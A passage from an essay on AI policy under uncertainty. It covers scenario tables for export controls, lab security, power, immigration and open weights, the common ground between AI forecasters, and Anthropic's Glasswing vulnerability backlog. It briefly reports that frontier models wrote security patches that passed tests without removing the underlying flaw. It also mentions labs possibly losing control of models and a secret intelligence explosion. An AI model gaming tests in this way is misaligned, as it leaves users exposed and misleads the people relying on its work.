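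Applying robust decision making to the payoff example means looking for the conditions under which the mix would be a mistake. The mix scores 85 if AI spreads slowly, so at even odds it beats lead-preservation as long as it scores more than 55 if AI explodes. Officials therefore need to find out whether half-strength controls and security would leak badly enough to push that second score below 55, but they don't need to settle whether it is 75 or 85.

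Unlike AI policymakers, the water agency had a model of rainfall and demand that people broadly trusted, and it could wait five years between checks. If AI capability doubles ten times a year, a government would need to check every few weeks and have its response ready in advance. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for where those forces would lead. Chorev and Predd want national security officials, whether bullish or bearish about AI, to be ready to adapt.

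### Eight worlds instead of two

Some policies depend on more than the speed of AI progress. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", hitting limits for a while and staying much better at some tasks than others? Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to copy American advances and sell them cheaply? Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds. The last column of the table covers spreading American AI, mostly abroad.

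| World | Export controls | Security | Spread of American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China racing | As tight as the government can enforce, on the whole chip supply chain | Harden weights, training data and data centres against theft and sabotage | No specific advice |
| 2. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China not racing | Stop China from buying the intellectual property of failed AI companies | Protect weights, compute and key staff | Selective, for allies and partners |
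| 3. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China racing | Useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to buy time | Prepare for attacks, since secrets will not last | Keep AI from rogue states and terrorists, with China's help |
| 4. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China not racing | Perhaps use a short lead to block others | Use the lead to strengthen defences and safeguards | Fast, before cheap Chinese systems take hold |
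| 5. Bounded AI, hard to catch up, China racing | Useful, if they don't hinder sales to other countries | Still matters, but less than wide use | Aggressive, at home as well as abroad |
| 6. Bounded AI, hard to catch up, China not racing | No specific advice | Keep critical parts at home | Safe systems before fast growth |
| 7. Bounded AI, easy to catch up, China racing | Little benefit, and possibly harmful | Little return from secrecy | A central aim of foreign policy, with public finance |
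| 8. Bounded AI, easy to catch up, China not racing | No specific advice | No specific advice | The main contest |

The advice on export controls depends at least as much on how easily rivals can catch up as on whether superintelligence is possible. Sullivan and Feldman support controls in worlds 1 and 5, although superintelligence is possible in only one of them. They have doubts about controls in worlds 3 and 7, where rivals catch up easily. Someone could therefore change their mind about superintelligence and keep the same view of chip controls.

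The evidence from 2026 doesn't neatly fit either answer to that question. Chinese labs can match an American model within months, but Chinese companies have been acquiring only about an eighth as much new compute as American ones. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this, since they think software may be easy to copy while hardware and skilled people are not. They expect controls to buy time if rivals catch up through distillation or theft but still lack chips. China's current position is close to this, which favours controls even if models leak.

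Sullivan and Feldman also list priorities that they think hold in most of the eight worlds, including compute and the electricity to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, managing the risks of AI, spreading American systems abroad and working with allies. Each is hard to object to, but together they cover most of AI policy, and the list isn't in order of funding priority. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* usefully suggests testing a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. Attracting AI researchers passes this test if humans still do most AI research in 2032. The story is much harder to write if AI automates the research in 2027, because a researcher who arrived that spring would have had little time to contribute.

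Sullivan and Feldman's procedure is more useful than their list. They want officials to choose the world they consider most likely and test each policy against it. Officials would then look at the worlds in which the country is most exposed, even if unlikely, and ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the first guess was wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each world. The National Security Council would stress-test policy against the eight worlds, while intelligence agencies watched for signs of a move from one to another.

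Some of those signs are already public. METR's measurements of progress at Anthropic bear on the first question, the number of days an open-weight model takes to match a closed one bears on the second, and the size of Chinese data centres bears on the third. The government lacks an agreed response to each.

### Testing the measures

The next table applies the same questions to individual measures. The ratings are rough judgements.

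| Measure | Value if AI explodes | Value if AI spreads slowly | Cost if it proves unnecessary | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can evaluate AI | High | Medium | Salaries and compute | Yes, but experts are hard to win back |
| Incident reporting | High | Medium | Paperwork | Yes |
| Basic security at labs | High, but not sufficient | High | Small | Yes |
| Security against top state hackers | Very high | Low | Slower research | Yes |
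| More electricity | High for the lead, but may speed up an explosion | High | Underused power plants and lines | No, but others can use the power |
| Skilled immigration | Low to medium | High | Small, with some risk of spying | For new arrivals |
| Cyber and biological defences | Medium to high | High | Small | Mostly |
| Selling advanced chips to China | Harmful | Unclear | A stronger rival | No |
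| Delaying open weights at the frontier | High | Low or negative | Less research and competition | Yes, by publishing later |

Expert evaluators are valuable partly because they help the government choose its other policies, and this help is worth most when hedging works badly. In the payoff example, at even odds, a perfect warning of which world was coming would raise the expected score from 82.5 to 100. A warning that was right 80% of the time would raise it only to 86, because a good mix of policies already protects the government against most mistakes. If only the poor mix were available, a sensible government would choose lead-preservation instead, with an expected score of 70, and the same imperfect warning would add 16 points.

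CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and that the government is trying to catch up. The government can close an evaluation office in a month but would need years to find and train the staff again, which is a good reason to build the office before anyone is sure it is needed.

Incident reports cost even less. On the explosion view, they can give early warning that labs are losing control of their models. On the diffusion view, they can help a hospital avoid repeating another hospital's failure. But they achieve little unless someone has the time to read them and the power to act on them.

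Basic security at labs clearly holds up under both beliefs, since it protects customers' data as well as model weights. The most demanding measures, such as shielded buildings, do not. If travel limits and office closures proved unnecessary, a lab could reverse them but not recover the lost research time. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is reasonably likely may still accept that loss, because the theft of a model can't be undone.

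**Electricity.** Frontier labs need power to train models, and everyone else needs it to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most emergency measures, support a more reliable grid because it would help both innovation and adoption. But the explosion view favours huge training sites, while the diffusion view favours smaller data centres near users. Webster thinks solar panels and batteries would suit the smaller sites because solar output and AI use both peak during working hours. A government unsure which view is right can start with power lines to places that have other customers. If demand for AI is lower than expected, a line into a growing city will still supply homes and factories, while a line to one remote training site may carry almost no power.

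Adding electricity supply holds up under both beliefs only for people who want AI to advance quickly. Anyone who thinks a faster intelligence explosion is more dangerous, as Daniel Kokotajlo does, will consider some of the extra power harmful.

Webster supports skilled immigration in all scenarios because labour is usually the largest cost in training a model. That argument is strongest for the next few years, because AI is taking over some of the work. The diffusion view gives a more lasting reason, since firms need many engineers to adapt AI to their own work, and an engineer who moves to the United States for AI can also work on something else. However, a larger research workforce gives foreign intelligence services more people to recruit.

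**Cyber and biological defences.** Narayanan and Kapoor call most resilience measures "no regret". The term is slightly generous, because the money could have gone elsewhere, but many of the measures would be worthwhile even without AI. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose that experts use AI to attack the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to find weaknesses. They would also pay independent researchers to report flaws, and not only in technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments to track access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts to try to get past the controls to find gaps.

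Their main evidence is the history of computer security. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the tools too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. Early on, though, 15-year-olds were able to take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that AI may upset the balance again for a while. The attackers in this history were also people using tools, so it is weaker evidence about an AI system that attacks on its own and improves faster than the defenders do.

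On the explosion view, resilience can make the race less dangerous. A lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something its rivals cannot recover from. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose greater resilience as an alternative to an all-out race. They draw on the Cold War, when developments in strategy made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that could survive being second for six months would have less reason to cut corners to be first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar argument about a slower contest, in which a country that loses a little less to AI accidents each year could gradually build a decisive advantage.

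The United States cannot recall chips it has sold, but a mistaken sale matters less each year. If it sold China chips equal to 10% of the world's AI compute, and the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, those chips would make up 3% of the total after one year and less than 1% after two. The government can lift mistaken export controls in a day, but a Chinese chip industry that had grown because of them would remain, and might matter more in ten years than it does now.

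On the explosion view, selling chips to China is clearly a worse mistake than restricting them, because the next two years matter most. On the diffusion view, restricting them could be worse, because it could help create a strong rival industry. That harm is smaller if China would have built the industry anyway, and its limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggest that it would have built much of it. Controls on advanced chips are therefore reasonable under both views, though the choice is much easier under the explosion view.

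Renting out compute is easier to reverse than selling chips, because the owner can cut off a customer, but the customer keeps any models it has already trained. A government that wanted to keep its options open could allow Chinese companies to rent chips to run existing models but not to train new ones, if inspectors could reliably tell the two uses apart.

**Open weights.** A lab cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, which favours a delay for a model clearly better than anything people can already download. If nothing bad happens and rivals catch up, the lab can publish the model a few months later. A permanent ban is much harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A ban would also deny outside researchers the access they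 need to study how models fail.

They put open models in a separate group of measures, which help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise promoting such measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course works only for models that haven't been published yet, so a government that follows this advice has to notice the danger before a model comes out.

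### What opponents agree on

People on both sides have asked for some of the same measures, which is the best evidence that those measures suit both views. In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, had brought them together and written the first draft.

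They agreed that nobody has found a way to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They did not want current AI to have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They called for compulsory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

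Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such an explosion, because they think a shortage of real-world data, among other things, will hold self-improvement back. But a government can reasonably watch for something it considers unlikely if doing so takes few resources and missing it would be disastrous.

The agreement rested partly on a shared forecast that may no longer hold. In November 2025, all five thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors thought this only slightly more likely than not. Kokotajlo now leans towards 2027 as the year AI research is fully automated. The recommendations have held up better than the forecast because audits and technical expertise are useful on either timetable.

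Their list differs from those of people who are mainly concerned with national power.

| Measure | Asterisk | Kapoor and Narayanan | Webster | Sullivan and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government that can follow AI progress | Yes | Yes | Implied, since policy should change with events | Yes |
| Transparency, audits or incident reports | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Only as general risk management |
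| Cyber and biological defences | As one benefit of wider use | Yes | Not listed | Mainly where AI is easy to copy |
| More or better electricity supply | Not listed | Yes, through a more reliable grid | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled immigration | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Security at AI companies | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, with help from the security services | Mainly where catching up is hard |

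Only the government's ability to follow AI progress appears in every column. The other differences come more from aims than from forecasts, so a measure can make sense despite uncertainty about AI and still appeal only to people with a particular goal. The Asterisk article looks for ways to prevent harm, while Webster looks for ways to keep the US ahead of China. Webster also recommends funding leading universities and warns against tariffs on AI goods from friendly countries, since these would raise American companies' costs and could help China obtain technology through redirected trade.

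The common ground in the Asterisk article does not cover chip controls, licences for frontier models, limits on open weights or an international slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can settle these questions. Restricting powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but they think it would concentrate power and make ordinary misuse harder to withstand. A partial restriction could bring both problems, like the poor mix in the payoff example. They do recommend compromise on research funding, where each side can pay for studies that the other would neglect.

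Both sides would fund the same alignment research next year, but they disagree about how much depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside controls to manage the effects of AI even if nobody fully solves alignment. AI Futures Project rejects that claim in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and thinks everything may depend on the research.

### A backlog of software flaws

Even a widely supported policy may lack anyone with the capacity to carry it out. Few people object to finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to do this. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find.

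Finding flaws has become easy. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Dealing with them is much slower. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck, a security company, which found that by early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

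The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger gives a higher number of fixes. It also shows where the work piles up:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
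| Patched | 629 |

Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. That share had doubled since 22 May, when Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard as showing 97 patches for 1,596 reports. But reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those months, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while another 21 were reported. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped looking for new flaws.

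Some of the criticism goes too far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 "reported findings", but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the larger number as every possible flaw that Claude produced, before any checks. Outside firms had checked only about a sixth of them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Not every unpatched flaw is an emergency, either. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

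The backlog is still a serious problem, because attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers, and false reports also take up their time. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. Even after a patch is released, users aren't protected until they install it.

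AI may eventually write the patches as well. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom succeeded. They often closed one route for an attacker and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but for now skilled engineers have to check the work. Paying maintainers to repair known flaws would therefore do more good than spending more on finding new ones.

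Kapoor and Narayanan see a wider version of this problem in the federal government. The president alone can impose an emergency restriction on AI companies, but resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local governments to act. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made all of that difficult. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both sides support.

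Differences in policies' chances of being carried out can reverse their ranking. Suppose a resilience programme would be worth 90 points whether AI advances explosively or spreads slowly, but has only a one-in-three chance of being carried out. Its expected value is 30. A restriction that one agency can impose on its own would be worth 60 if AI advances explosively and 20 if it spreads slowly, which averages 40 at even odds. The government would do better to choose the restriction unless it could raise the programme's chances above about 44%.
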